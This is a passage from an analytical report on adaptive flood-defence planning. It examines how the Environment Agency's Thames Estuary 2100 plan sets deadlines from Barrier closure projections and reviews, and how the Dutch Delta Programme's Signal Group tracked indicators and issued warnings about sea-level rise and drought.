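These errors are fairly harmless, because no deadline depends directly on the number of shops or ferry passengers. Changes to the starting tide levels matter more, because they can move a deadline even when the sea has risen exactly as predicted. The agency measures future rises from one calculated starting height for the storm tide and another for ordinary spring tides. By 2021 it had lowered its estimate for the storm tide and raised its estimate for spring tides.

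#### Habitat and attitudes

The plan also commits the Environment Agency to replacing protected habitat that the defences destroy. Mudflats and saltmarsh would normally move inland as the sea rises, but they shrink where flood walls block them. In 2016 the agency expected to create 1,200 hectares of new habitat over the life of the plan, which included a margin for uncertainty. By 2021, after reviewing the original modelling with Natural England, the government's nature adviser, it projected a loss of 598 hectares by 2105.

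The agency found the modelling error by checking the model, and monitoring had little to do with this correction. The aerial surveys had found that the saltmarsh grew by 6% between 2012 and 2018, and that the whole area between high and low tide grew by 2.5%, even without counting the new habitat the agency had helped to create. The agency treated this growth as possibly a short-term variation and kept planning for losses. It expected to lose 58 hectares by 2025, another 45 by 2055 and the remaining 495 over the following fifty years, so surveys can't test most of the projection until the second half of the century.

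The largest gap in the monitoring is residents' views, for which two rounds produced no usable measure. The Environment Agency used national data in 2016 and planned about 300 face-to-face interviews for the next round, as a baseline for later comparisons. The pandemic forced it to cancel the interviews, which it promised to reschedule. *Updating the Thames Estuary 2100 Plan* (2020) summarises an online survey from that summer, but the agency judged that too few members of the public had answered for the results to be representative. Most of what it could report came from organisations, 70% of which considered tidal flooding more important than they had ten years before.

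### The limit of fifty closures a year

For most of these indicators, the agency has published no value at which it would act. An exception is the number of Barrier closures, which it wants to keep to an average of 50 a year or fewer because each one interrupts shipping, wears the machinery and leaves less time for maintenance. If the gates had to close more often than that, the agency could no longer rely on them to work.

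Strictly speaking, 50 closures is a threshold rather than a trigger, because waiting until the average reaches it would leave no time to raise the upstream walls. (Higher walls reduce closures because they can hold back tides that would otherwise require shutting the gates.) The agency has not published a lower number to serve as the trigger. Instead, it projects when the average will reach 50 and makes that the deadline for raising the walls, so a calculated date triggers the works.

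Some arithmetic shows why the difference matters. Suppose that operators now close the Barrier five times a year, and that every 10 cm of sea-level rise doubles the number of tides high enough to require it. After 10 cm they close it ten times a year, after 20 cm twenty times, and after about 33 cm fifty times. When the count stands at 25, only halfway to the limit, just 10 cm of rise remains. At the recent rate that would take about 28 years. At the 13 mm a year needed to reach the high scenario, it would take less than eight. (The real relationship is more complicated, but the agency also expects closures to increase faster as the sea-level rise speeds up.)

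#### Why the count is hard to read

The limit is an average, but the Environment Agency does not say over how many years. Operators closed the Barrier 50 times in the winter of 2013–14. PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* describes the limit as a maximum for any one year. On that reading the Barrier had reached the limit, but its ten-year average was far below it.

The winter of 2013–14 was very unusual. Only eight of the 38 "closure years" (which run from summer to summer) between 1982 and mid-2020 had more than five closures. Three had more than ten: 24 in 2000–01, 20 in 2002–03 and 50 in 2013–14. These three years account for about half of all the Barrier's closures up to mid-2020.

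*Before the flood*, a press article reposted on e-mc2.gr, gives four Barrier closures in the 1980s, 35 in the 1990s, 75 in the 2000s and 74 in the 2010s. The last two totals are similar only because of 2013–14. If operators had closed the Barrier as rarely then as in the other years of that decade, the 2010s total would have been about 27, a sharp fall from the 2000s. The agency found no statistically significant increase in annual closures by 2021, but with numbers this uneven, a real increase could easily go undetected for a long time.

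The count also combines closures made for different reasons. Most closures in 2013–14 were a response to heavy rain, not high seas. When the Thames is in flood, operators can shut the gates to keep the tide out, which leaves room upstream for the river water and protects parts of west London. The agency planned to phase out this use by 2035 to save closures for the tides. When it does, the count will drop even as the sea keeps rising, and anyone reading the series will have to allow for the change. Some people will also lose protection, and the Environment Agency's *West London Communities project* is modelling the effects for places such as Richmond, Twickenham and Kingston.

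Forecast accuracy also affects the number of closures. If the upstream walls can hold back a 5 m tide and forecasts can be wrong by 20 cm, operators have to close the Barrier whenever the forecast is above 4.8 m. If forecasts can be wrong by 40 cm, the cut-off falls to 4.6 m, and operators will close the Barrier for many tides that would have done no harm. The agency's projections assume that every forecast will be accurate to within 20 cm by 2040. Almost all forecasts were that accurate by 2021, but the agency warned that it might have to raise the walls earlier if it could not reduce the number of precautionary closures.

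The total number of closures is still the right measure of strain on the machinery, since the gates wear out whatever the reason for closing them. The figures would be much more useful for measuring sea level rise if the agency separated tidal closures from those for river floods.

#### Projecting the closures

In the original plan, the agency projected Thames Barrier closures from the average height of spring tides alone. This method accounts for the slow rise in sea level but leaves out rivers and forecasting errors. In 2021–22 the agency worked with Ivan Haigh of the University of Southampton to build a better tool, which Brand and Haigh describe as a Monte Carlo model in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*.

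A Monte Carlo model repeats a calculation many times with different random inputs. To project closures in, say, 2045, the analysts choose a scenario for sea-level rise and add it to the tides, which they can calculate decades ahead. They can't predict storms that far ahead, so the model draws surges at random from those that might plausibly occur. It can also account for changes in river flow and forecast accuracy. Then it counts how often operators would have to close the gates in that simulated year. After many repetitions, the analysts have the average, minimum and maximum number of closures, and they can find the year in which the average reaches 50.

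They can also change one assumption at a time, for example by supposing that forecasts never improve. This partly solves the problem of mixed causes, because the tool can separate influences that the raw count combines. The minimum and maximum help show whether a winter like 2013–14 is a warning or just bad luck.

Haigh, D'Arcy and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Acceleration in the Number of Closures of Storm Surge Barriers*, applied the method to two barriers and found that a rapid acceleration in closures was very likely at both. Sea-level rise was the main cause, but the 18.6-year cycle also had a strong influence. Near the cycle's peak, closures may reach the limit years earlier than the long-term trend implies, and then fall again. The agency allowed for these peaks when it used the tool to bring forward the 2065 deadline.

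It is harder to judge how far to trust the tool. Haigh and colleagues posted their paper as a preprint in October 2024, before peer review, and the agency had already used the results in its plan. The agency also paid for the work and employs James Brand, who helped develop the tool. This doesn't make the projections wrong, and an operator has good reason to be involved because it knows best how it decides to close its gates. But future closures will test the model only slowly, because they vary so much from winter to winter that a run of years with few closures would fit many different projections.

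The results also depend heavily on what the agency does. In the reposted article, Haigh estimated that the Barrier would reach the end of its life by 2030 or 2035 if operators kept closing it for river floods. If they stopped, improved the forecasts and eventually raised the walls, he was fairly confident that it could last until 2050 or 2060.

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Thames Barrier closures were expected to reach 50 a year by 2035, according to *Лондон решил досрочно возвести новую дамбу от наводнений* on the Russian news site 72news.ru. The same article gave the total since the Barrier's construction as more than 220. The total was approaching 200 in February 2021, which suggests only four or five closures a year since then. The annual number would have to rise about tenfold in nine years to reach 50. At the recent rate the sea will rise only about 3 cm in that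 time, so the forecast presumably also relies on river floods and the tidal cycle. If the forecast is right, the agency will have to prepare while the number of closures still looks normal.

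## What did the Thames plan change because of its monitoring?

In April 2023, at the end of its scheduled ten-year review, the Environment Agency brought forward the deadline for raising the river walls upstream of the Thames Barrier by fifteen years and the deadline for choosing the Barrier's successor by ten years. Operators were still closing the Barrier only about five times a year on average. Most of the changes resulted from new projections and revised assumptions about the works, with measurements in the estuary contributing little.

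| | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| First raising of the upstream defences | by 2065 | by 2050 |
| Second raising of the upstream defences | by 2100 | by 2090 |
| First raising of the downstream defences | by 2040 | by 2040 |
| Planning time for the downstream works | 5 years | 10–15 years |
| Decision on the Barrier's successor | by 2050 | by 2040 |
| Successor in operation | by 2070 | by 2070 |
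| Options for the successor | Two favourites | All open |

The Thames Barrier's successor may be a new barrier or an upgraded version of the present one. According to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, last updated in December 2025, some upstream walls must be raised by about 50 cm by 2050, and some downstream walls by 30 to 60 cm by 2040.

### Why the upstream deadline moved

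When the Environment Agency announced the update, it attributed the 2050 deadline to better climate models and an accelerating rise in sea level. The rise at Southend has accelerated, but the rate the agency reported in 2021 was close to what the original plan had projected. New measurements alone would have given the agency little reason to abandon the 2065 deadline.

Projections of sea level rise had changed more than the sea level itself. The agency replaced the original plan's figure of 90 cm with 1.15 m, from the highest scenario in UKCP18, the Met Office's 2018 national projections. The agency's national guidance recommends more caution where a flood would do extreme damage, as it would in London. The agency presented the higher figure as a precaution and planned to test other scenarios alongside it.

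The agency had also raised its estimate of how high ordinary spring tides already were. If the town with the sea wall found that the sea had started 5 cm higher than its engineers thought and was rising 5 mm a year, the wall would reach its threshold ten years sooner.

Brand and Haigh report that the agency also allowed for peaks in the tidal cycle. Haigh and colleagues estimate when the average number of closures will pass the limit of 50 a year if nobody raises the walls. This happens in the 2040s in the most extreme of their four scenarios for sea-level rise, in the 2050s in the medium and high scenarios, and in the 2060s in the low one. The old deadline of 2065 might therefore still be adequate if the world cuts emissions quickly, while the new one of 2050 could be slightly late in the most extreme scenario.

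Neither the agency's announcement nor Brand and Haigh's account gives how much of the fifteen years came from the higher projection, the higher starting level or the tidal peaks, so it is impossible to say how far the deadline would have moved if, for instance, the agency had kept its old projection and changed only the method.

Haigh and colleagues also simulated raising the upstream walls by 50 cm in 2050 and closing the barrier less often for river floods, under the high scenario. The average fell from nearly 50 closures a year to about today's level. It climbed back to 50 shortly before 2090, when a second raising lowered it again, and passed 50 for the last time just before 2120. By then the agency expects to need a barrier with locks, because even higher walls would spoil the riverside.

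Better forecasting would also reduce the number of closures. Under the high scenario, Haigh and colleagues project 31 closures a year in the 2040s if forecasts are wrong by 20 cm, and 49 if they are wrong by 30 cm. The extra 10 cm of error adds as many closures as moving from the high scenario to the most extreme one. In *What needs to be done across the estuary (outcomes)*, its list of the plan's commitments, the Environment Agency promises to make its tidal forecasts as accurate as possible by 2030.

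### Why the other parts of the plan changed

The higher projection implied an earlier deadline for the downstream walls, but the Environment Agency had lowered its estimate of the starting height of the storm tide, which implied a later one. In 2021 the agency thought these two changes alone might let it move the deadline beyond 2040. It was also studying waves and how storm tides travel up the estuary, and in 2023 it kept the 2040 deadline.

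The Environment Agency now allows 10 to 15 years for planning instead of 5 because its partners asked it to set out the steps needed to raise the downstream defences. To finish by 2040, planning that takes 15 years should have started in 2025, and planning that takes 10 must start by 2030. Neither date allows time for construction. The agency, councils and owners have until 2030 to produce a plan for raising the defences, so they have very little time to spare.

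The agency also moved the decision on the Barrier's successor earlier because of lead time. It still expects to need the successor by 2070, but it now allows 30 years instead of 20 between the decision and the finished works, to leave enough time for planning and approval. In the sea-wall formula, the threshold is unchanged and the lead time is ten years longer, a correction that could not have come from tide-gauge data.

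The Environment Agency originally favoured either upgrading the Thames Barrier or building a new one at Long Reach, further downstream, but a review of costs reopened the choice. By 2023 the agency had found that the costs and benefits of the options were much closer together than before. It now lists seven options, four of which come out nearly equal: the two original favourites, an upgrade combined with flood-storage areas, and a new barrier at Gravesend Reach. The other three have locks and a second set of gates, which the agency can't justify at the sea-level rise it currently projects. It will reassess all seven by 2030.

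The drawback of keeping the options open is that the agency needs rights to land for every option until it chooses one, and demand for land in the estuary is very high. In December 2025 the agency published maps of the two areas where a new barrier might go, covering 4 km² around Long Reach and 7 km² around Gravesend Reach.

### Did an indicator reach a trigger?

The changes to the Thames plan came from its scheduled review rather than from its indicators. By mid-2024 operators had closed the Thames Barrier 221 times in 42 years, an average of 5.3 a year, and the Environment Agency had found no significant upward trend when it checked in 2021. Only one indicator, the condition of the defences, had missed a published standard. The agency responded with repairs and did not change the deadlines.

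Reviewing the plan on a fixed schedule also causes delay. The Met Office published its projections in 2018, and the agency changed the deadlines in 2023. Those five years did little harm because the deadline was several decades away, but they would have used up a quarter of the old 20-year lead time for the Barrier.

The agency would probably have reconsidered 2065 even without its ten indicators, because its national guidance recommends the new projections for flood strategies throughout England. The plan's design made the change easier, since the agency could move the dates without redesigning the works.

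The monitoring data also helped the agency calculate when to act, although no reading showed that the time had come. Haigh and colleagues built the closure tool using water levels recorded at Southend since 1911 and river flows recorded at Teddington since 1883, then checked whether it reproduced the closures that operators had actually made. Without these records, the agency would have had much less reason to trust any date for raising the walls.

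### What has the agency delivered since 2012?

The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* schedules maintenance and planning until 2035 and upgrades between 2035 and 2050, so most of the building was always planned for later. For now, the agency can be judged mainly on whether it has kept the existing system in repair and prepared for the upgrades.

| Commitment | Due | Position in October 2026 |
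|---|---|---|
| Ten-year maintenance programme | March 2025 | Completed |
| Fifteen-year review of the indicators | 2025 | Published in August 2026 |
| Road map for choosing the Barrier's successor | 2025 | Unknown |
| Investment strategy | 2025 | Apparently late |
| Work on how to raise the walls, and on owners' legal duties | 2025 | Unknown |
| Riverside strategies | 2030 | Not yet due |
| Joint plan for raising the defences | 2030 | Not yet due |
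| End of closures for smaller river floods | 2035 | Not yet due |

The maintenance programme, TEAM2100, is the largest project the agency has finished. It began in 2015, with the engineering firm Jacobs and the builder Balfour Beatty as partners, and cost more than £450 million. Workers repaired cracked brick walls at Deptford and replaced worn tracks on the Barrier's gates. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary Asset Management (TEAM) 2100 programme*, the work improved protection for over 34,000 homes, saved £110 million and exceeded its original target for flood protection.

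That is the agency's assessment of its own programme, and the 2021 condition figures were less favourable. By 2023 the agency was citing faster deterioration as one reason for higher costs. Still, TEAM2100 has the plan's clearest link between measurement and works. Engineers surveyed the defences and used the results to decide what to repair first. The link is short because a repair takes a few years at most and the agency maintains many of the walls itself. Any competent owner of old flood walls would do much the same without an adaptive plan.

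This work included the sea defences on the southern shore of Canvey Island, near the mouth of the estuary. They now give 6,432 properties better protection, according to the Environment Agency's *Better flood protection target exceeded* (2026).

The preparations for a decision on the Barrier are harder to follow. The Environment Agency promised that by 2025 it would produce a road map of the steps. The update history of its page of plan documents records the fifteen-year review in August 2026 but no road map or investment strategy. The agency may have shared a road map with its partners without publishing it there. There is stronger evidence that the investment strategy is late, because in May 2026 the agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* still gave the delivery date as "by 2025".

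Riverside strategies are local plans that combine higher walls with new paths, parks and buildings. Newham and the City of London were already working on theirs in 2021. The strategies are meant to raise walls when riverside sites are redeveloped, so that developers pay some of the cost and residents get other improvements along with a taller wall. Developers may raise a wall at once or prepare it to be raised later. In the 2022 consultation on the update, some respondents asked the Environment Agency to bring forward the date after which developers must raise walls rather than only prepare them.

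The plan to stop closing the Barrier for smaller river floods could make closures much less frequent, since river flow contributed to 102 of the 221 closures that Haigh and colleagues counted. Operators will still close it for major floods, which the agency defined in the consultation as river flows of at least 600 cubic metres a second combined with an average spring tide. The commitment to end closures for smaller floods depends on alternative protection being ready, and residents wanted to know who would pay for that protection.

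### Will London need a new barrier by 2050?

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that senior Environment Agency officials expected the Barrier to need replacing between 2050 and 2060, up to twenty years ahead of the plan. *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, by Rosanes, gives the fullest account outside the newspaper. The officials believed the gates were wearing out faster because operators had used them more than anticipated. They put the replacement cost at £20 billion or more, against earlier public estimates of £6 billion to £9 billion, and said construction could take up to 30 years.

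The officials are unnamed, and second-hand accounts differ on whether they spoke to the newspaper (Rosanes) or warned ministers (The Greenwich Wire, a local news site). Their explanation is also hard to reconcile with the published counts. Five closures a year is not obviously more than planners expected in 2012, although the original designers may have expected fewer. The IET, a British engineering institution, notes that the Barrier's builders expected it to last until 2030. The agency later extended that to 2070.

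The agency's date of 2070 is when it expects the Barrier to stop giving the required protection against storm tides as the sea rises, while the officials' dates concern wear. London might need a replacement early even if the sea rises exactly as projected, because a barrier can be high enough but too worn to rely on. The officials' dates also match Ivan Haigh's earlier estimate in the article that e-mc2.gr reposted.

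If the officials are right, the present 2040 deadline for deciding on a replacement is also too late. The agency allows 30 years from decision to operation, so a replacement needed by 2060 requires a decision by 2030, and one needed by 2050 required a decision in 2020. Waiting until 2040 would leave London relying on a worn-out Barrier for ten to twenty years, unless engineers could extend its life or build the replacement faster.

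Rosanes also reports doubts within the agency about whether it can raise the upstream walls, because so many landowners would have to cooperate. Higher walls are supposed to reduce how often the Barrier has to close. If the walls aren't raised and operators don't change how they use the gates, Haigh and colleagues project an average of 298 closures a year by the 2090s under the high scenario, about six times the limit.

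The agency has publicly kept to its dates. In its December 2025 guidance, it expects to keep the present Barrier in service until 2070 and to make a decision by 2040. Caroline Douglass, its executive director for flood risk, told the *Financial Times* that the agency was "actively assessing options", including an upgrade or replacement. In the reply quoted by The Greenwich Wire, she neither confirmed nor disputed the earlier dates.

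The Environment Agency published the summary of its fifteen-year review in the same month. The review can be compared with the agency's 2021 finding, which rated the mechanical and electrical systems of its major barriers as highly reliable overall but expected the ageing Thames Barrier to need longer and more frequent maintenance. Because the dispute is about the machinery, a clear fall in that rating would support the officials' dates, but more sea-level data would not.

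### Who has to act, and who will pay?

The agency can set a deadline for raising a wall, but somebody else usually has to do the work. The agency maintains 12% of the fixed defences (39% by length), mostly towards the sea, and other owners maintain most of those upstream of the Barrier. The deadline that moved by fifteen years therefore applies mainly to people who had no say in the tide-gauge analysis and may never have read the plan.

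The duties of wall owners are unclear. The Environment Agency has the power to repair a wall in very poor condition, but no duty to do so. Respondents to the 2022 consultation asked, among other things, whether it can compel an owner to build a higher wall. Of the 48 who gave a view on the deadlines for raising the walls, 20 supported them as they stood, 23 wanted amendments and 5 were opposed. Maintaining the existing defences had full support from 31 respondents, and only 1 was opposed. The agency responded by setting out the steps and who must take them, and left the question of its legal powers to its later work.

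Funding is also uncertain. The Environment Agency estimates that the whole plan will cost £16.2 billion from 2023 to 2100, about 50% more than it estimated in 2012. It attributes the increase to inflation, faster deterioration and a better understanding of the defences. Government grants will not cover the full cost, and the agency can receive them only if it also secures contributions from those who benefit. If a new barrier costs £20 billion, it alone will exceed the agency's estimate for the whole plan, although the two figures may use different price years. The government's flood programme for all of England is worth at least £10.5 billion up to 2036.

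The plan's advisory group anticipated these problems. In a letter to Thérèse Coffey, then environment secretary, it asked for the plan to have statutory status in spatial planning and a long-term source of funding. It also asked for continued support for local authorities and a government review of how to maintain and pay for defences that the agency does not own. UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group* lists the members, who included the chief executives of the Port of London Authority and of Flood Re, the national flood reinsurance scheme.

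Statutory status would matter because a council can grant permission for flats on land needed for a future wall or barrier. For now the agency relies on advice and persuasion, which sometimes work. It warned against ground-floor homes near the Barrier, and Greenwich Council's draft local plan now proposes taller buildings along the Charlton riverside, disappointing local groups who had hoped for low ones. In the 2023 update, the agency also asks each council to write its riverside strategy into its statutory local plan by 2030, which would achieve part of what the advisers wanted.

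### Has the agency waited too long?

Well before the newspaper reports, some respondents to the 2022 consultation wanted a preferred successor by 2030 and a decision before 2040. One council warned that if the agency waited even until 2030, developers might build on the best sites and leave only worse or more expensive options. Another respondent asked the agency not to rule out any option in 2030, because one that looks too expensive then may be affordable by 2040.

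The Environment Agency replied that the road map could lead to a decision before 2040, and that it would assess all the options more thoroughly by 2030. That answer is reasonable if the road map exists and officials are following it.

Waiting is most valuable when new information is likely to show which option is best. On present estimates, four options are almost equally good, so the agency would lose little by choosing any of them today. Better forecasts or firmer building costs might still show that one is clearly best, and the flood-storage option in particular depends on more reliable forecasting. But each extra year leaves the agency trying to protect several sites instead of one, and uses up lead time that may be needed for the Barrier.

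The case for deciding by 2030 is therefore stronger than it was in 2023, even if the officials' dates prove somewhat pessimistic. The agency already plans to start its next full update by then. The successor takes about 30 years to plan and build, so choosing it only when the average number of closures approaches 50 would be too late.

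## What has the Dutch Signal Group noticed, and what followed?

In 2017 the Dutch Delta Programme set up the Signal Group, a standing panel of experts, to look out for anything that might make the programme's plans out of date. The group's most important warning was that the sea might rise much faster after 2050 than planners had assumed. The government spent six years studying this, and in September 2026 the head of the programme advised the government to start preparing to replace the storm-surge barrier near Rotterdam. But the group did not maintain the indicators it had chosen, and the people involved disagree about how much of the research happened because of the group.

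### Who decides what

The Delta Commissioner (*Deltacommissaris*) heads the programme. Every year he draws up a proposal with ministries, provinces, municipalities and regional water authorities, and the minister of infrastructure sends it to parliament on budget day in September. The Water Act requires this (Kabinet, 2025). Each edition is numbered for the following year, so the 2027 edition came out in September 2026. The cabinet adds its response to the Commissioner's advice. He can't order works himself, because the minister and the other authorities decide.

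The proposal covers two kinds of long-term choice: national Delta decisions, and preferred strategies, which set out the measures each region expects to take. Under the motto "annually if we must, every six years if we can", the partners hold a scheduled review of both every six years but can also change a strategy in any year in between.

Adaptive delta management is the method that connects the yearly work to the long-term choices. Delta Programme's *Adaptive delta management* gives the example of an old lock. If engineers replace it because of its age, and a higher water level requires a pump on the same spot ten years later, they have to build there twice. Planners therefore try to time the replacement of locks, dams and barriers to fit the strategies. They also prefer measures they can enlarge in steps. For example, one channel brings fresh water to the west of the country in dry periods,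 and ten smaller projects are increasing its capacity from about 7 to about 15 cubic metres a second. Nine of them were complete when the page was written.

In its 2015 edition, the programme relied on monitoring for the coast and fresh water, where it expected measurements to show in time whether to speed up or slow down. Along the rivers, it instead chose to reserve land for the highest flow it thought possible, because measuring first and scaling up afterwards would take too long.

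### How a finding becomes a decision

In 2016 PBL, the government's environmental assessment agency, designed a monitoring framework for the Delta Programme. To ensure that the programme adapted, PBL recommended a method for tracking outside changes and a group to report what those changes meant. An external evaluation of the Signal Group, *Resultaten externe evaluatie Signaalgroep Deltaprogramma en aanbevelingen voor vervolg* (Petersen and van Popering-Verkerk, 2022), traces how the programme took up this advice.

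The first members came from the national weather institute KNMI, the PBL, the water research institute Deltares, Wageningen University and Rijkswaterstaat, the national water agency. Statistics Netherlands joined as well, and the ministry sends an observer. At first the Commissioner's staff chaired the group, so they were in effect advising their own boss. Bart van den Hurk of Deltares took over as chair in 2019.

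The programme gave the group a rule for sorting what it found:

- If the consequences are large, near and certain, it advises changing the strategy soon.
- If they look large but their size or timing is uncertain, it advises more research.
- Otherwise the matter waits for the next six-yearly reassessment.

The rule is sensible, but it has no numbers, so members have to judge what counts as large or near. It also leaves out lead time. If a defence takes 20 to 30 years to put in place, a problem expected in 2055 may need a decision between 2025 and 2035. Someone who looks only at when the harm arrives would call the problem distant and ask for research.

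Under the timetable it published in 2021, the Signal Group scans for developments in January, drafts its advice by June and delivers it in October to the Commissioner, who puts it to the programme's steering group. The regional programmes then work out any changes to their strategies, which appear in the following September's edition at the earliest. The Signal Group's advice on drought, for example, is dated November 2020. The steering group discussed it before the end of that year, and the September 2021 edition reported that the freshwater programme was acting on it.

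### Eight indicators and no triggers

In 2018 the group chose eight indicators, which international reviewers considered good enough to start with.

| Indicator | What the group planned to follow |
|---|---|
| Sea level | Projected rise by 2050, 2100 and 2200; sand added to the coast each year; closures of three storm-surge barriers; winter days when water can't drain to the sea |
| Extreme river flows | Projected high and low flows of the Rhine and Meuse in 2050 and 2100 |
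| Land use and population | Regional forecasts for 2050 |
| Drought | Shortfall of rain against evaporation |
| Salt water | How often, and for how long, freshwater intakes have to shut |
| Flooding from rain | Extreme rainfall in one hour and in two days |
| Heat | Heatwaves, days above 30 °C and nights above 20 °C |
| New knowledge | Findings that change the assumptions about damage, casualties or costs |

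For each indicator, the published list gives the reason for watching it and the organisation that supplies the figures. It gives no value at which anyone should act, so the indicators have no triggers. Several are not measurements. For example, the first item under sea level is a projection, which changes when climate scientists revise their models, even if the readings from coastal gauges stay the same.

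Petersen and van Popering-Verkerk found that the group had not followed the eight indicators systematically. Its online dashboard did not show the indicators selected in 2018. One person involved told them that a fixed list had proved too rigid to keep up with events. Another thought that the group had managed well enough with a few big indicators, but that it should analyse its existing ones properly before discussing new ones.

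Measurement continued, but the readings were no longer regularly compared with the assumptions behind the strategies. KNMI, Rijkswaterstaat and others have large collections of data, and the evaluators heard that the difficulty was bringing them together for the group. This failure is less visible than a broken gauge and probably worse for an adaptive plan. In 2024 the Commissioner decided that the group would stop keeping a dashboard and use data collected elsewhere. The programme's English web page still describes the group's method as based on eight indicators.

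### The sea-level signal

In its first advice, in July 2017, the group drew attention to a high-end scenario for sea-level rise by 2100. That September the Delta Programme said it was still on course, but reported new findings from KNMI that the sea might rise faster than its scenarios assumed. The group returned to the subject in October 2018, and in 2019 the minister initiated a Sea Level Rise Knowledge Programme.

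New research on ice sheets probably prompted the signal, which was about a possible acceleration in sea-level rise after 2050. The group's instructions named the stability of ice sheets as an example of the knowledge it should follow, and one person the evaluators interviewed complained that a group so concerned with faster sea-level rise had no expert on Antarctica. Tide gauges did not prompt the signal, because they could not have recorded an acceleration after 2050. Whether the Dutch records already showed any acceleration was disputed at the time, and the studies that found one came out only in 2022 and 2023.

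The ministry doubted that such a weak signal justified looking into changes to existing decisions. Both the ministry and the Commissioner could accept starting a joint research programme, which is also what the sorting rule prescribes for a large but uncertain threat.

It is less clear that the group caused the programme. The Delta Programme presents the group as the cause. Some of Petersen and van Popering-Verkerk's interviewees agreed, but others said that the research was already being planned and that the group was one of many pushing for it. The evaluators did not settle the question, and it would be hard to settle now because anyone in Dutch water management who followed the science would have heard the same news about the ice.

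#### What six years of research produced

The knowledge programme was in its last phase by November 2025, according to the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Kamerbrief aanbieding heruitgave 'Ruimte voor Zeespiegelstijging'* (2025), a memo to the minister. The programme's main products concern the country's long-term options and when it must choose between them.

The first exploration of long-term directions appeared in March 2024, and a revised version in November 2025 added a fourth direction. ENW, the network of flood-safety experts that advises the ministry, lists all four in its *Reflectie op het rapport Ruimte voor Zeespiegelstijging 2* (2026). Roughly translated, they are to move with the water, protect the existing land, build out towards the sea, or let the land grow along with the sea.

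A separate report turned the research into adaptation pathways, and another set out when decisions would fall due. These dates come closest to the deadlines in the planning theory. ENW's *Tijdlijnen Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging* (2026) records that in October 2025 the ministry asked for an outside opinion on the dates, and that it received one four months later. ENW's *Eindrapport Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging* (2026), the network's advice on the final report, followed in May, less than four months before the Commissioner presented the reassessment that was to use the results.

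Two of the people interviewed for the 2022 evaluation criticised the programme. One called it more of a talking programme than a knowledge programme, with too much detailed modelling by engineering firms and no policy analysis. The other said that officials came to scientists for answers even where none existed yet. This researcher had applied for a few million euros to bring together all the relevant Dutch research groups to work on early warning signs of sea-level rise. The application failed, and the ministry contributed no more than a few tens of thousands. These are the views of two people halfway through the programme, one of whom had lost a bid for funding. Even so, it is odd that a country that plans to adapt in response to warning signs spends so little on researching them.

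Nine years passed between the first advice and the 2026 proposals. At the rate measured for 2000–2019, the sea would have risen about 2.6 cm in that time, so the country fell only slightly behind. But nine years is between a third and a half of the time needed to build a large defence. By the end of that period, the government had a set of options and dates but had not yet chosen among them.

### What became of the other advice

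The group has advised the Commissioner almost every year. Petersen and van Popering-Verkerk list the subjects of this advice up to 2021, and the Delta Programme lists the later editions.

| Year | Main subjects | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | High-end sea-level scenario, heavier showers | Further advice on sea level in 2018 |
| 2018 | Faster sea-level rise, river flows, drought, heat, land use | Research: the Sea Level Rise Knowledge Programme. Topics for the first reassessment |
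| 2019 | Sea level, drainage at the Afsluitdijk, subsidence, population | Research: a check of the dike standards, which stayed the same |
| 2020 | Drought, heat, public attitudes, COVID-19 | Work within the freshwater programme |
| 2021 | Faster climate change, unpredictable extremes, cities | A summary for the regions, and a mention in the Commissioner's advice to the minister |
| 2022 | Spatial development, social resilience, erratic weather | A reply from the Commissioner, but no known change of strategy |
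| 2023 | No advice | |
| 2024 | Tipping points, low river flows, climate data for individual homes | No known change of strategy before the second reassessment |

The 2019 advice shows the system working as planned, although the flood protection standards did not change. The government wanted a million new homes by 2040. More people and property behind a dike can justify a stricter standard, so the group asked whether the standards were still right. Analysts found that the planned growth was within the range of the scenarios used to set the standards, so they kept them.

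After the 2020 drought advice, the freshwater programme began to examine how much water shortage farming, nature and other users could bear, including the damage that builds up over several dry years. Adaptive planning calls these limits thresholds, and nobody had yet defined them.

The later replies are vaguer. Deltacommissaris (2023) wrote that the advice on erratic weather had strengthened his belief that stress tests and crisis exercises did not yet fully reflect recent knowledge of the climate. He agreed with the advice, and this may have led to better exercises, but it is hard to tell from outside.

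No change of strategy in any year can be traced with confidence to the group's advice. The evaluators warn that such links are hard to prove because decisions draw on many sources. The record suggests that the group mainly puts subjects on the agenda rather than triggering works.

#### The rivers in 2024

The clearest signal from measurements was a strong fall in low river flows since the mid-1990s. The Signal Group (Signaalgroep Deltaprogramma, 2024) reported this from a Deltares analysis that combined records from ten rivers in north-west Europe. The rivers all depend mainly on rain, so a change in the climate should affect them in a similar way, and pooling their records averages out some of the chance variation that hides a trend in a single river. The analysis showed no upward trend in high flows.

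The group compared the trend for the Rhine with the official climate scenarios. Average summer flow already seemed to be below the likely range that a fairly dry scenario gives for 2050, though the advice's summary table instead puts the trend at the low end of that range. The lowest seven-day flows were somewhat less dry than in the scenarios. The group thought that people taking more water from the rivers might explain part of the decline.

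The Signal Group advised the programme to check whether other measures of drought were also changing faster than the plan had assumed, and whether that was a reason to revise the scenarios and bring freshwater measures forward. It was again recommending research, even though the change it reported was important and had already been observed. Less than two years later, in the summer of 2026, the Rhine fell to its lowest level in 80 years and the government declared a water shortage. A single dry summer doesn't prove the trend, and no freshwater project begun in late 2024 would have done much by then, but the shortage does show how soon damage can follow a signal.

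The same advice covered tipping points, where a part of the climate system shifts abruptly and perhaps permanently. For the Dutch coast, the group cited an upper estimate of 2.5 m of sea-level rise by 2100 if emissions are very high. It also cited several recent studies on the collapse of the Atlantic current that warms Europe, including one that estimated a 60% chance of collapse before 2050 unless emissions fall sharply. The group acknowledged that another of these studies had been heavily criticized, and the estimates differ widely. It mainly asked for more intensive, permanent monitoring of signs that a tipping point is near. The group had not managed such monitoring for its own eight indicators, so the request will help only if an institute accepts the task and gets the money for it.

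### What the evaluators found

The group's secretary commissioned the evaluation in March 2022. The evaluators interviewed 15 people, one of whom called the group the best-kept secret in The Hague. They also sent a survey to between 3,500 and 4,000 people who work on the Delta Programme or follow it. Only 152 completed it, about 4%, and two-thirds of those did not know the group. Twenty-two had seen its latest advice. People who had heard of the group were probably more likely to respond, so the share of all recipients who did not know it may be higher.

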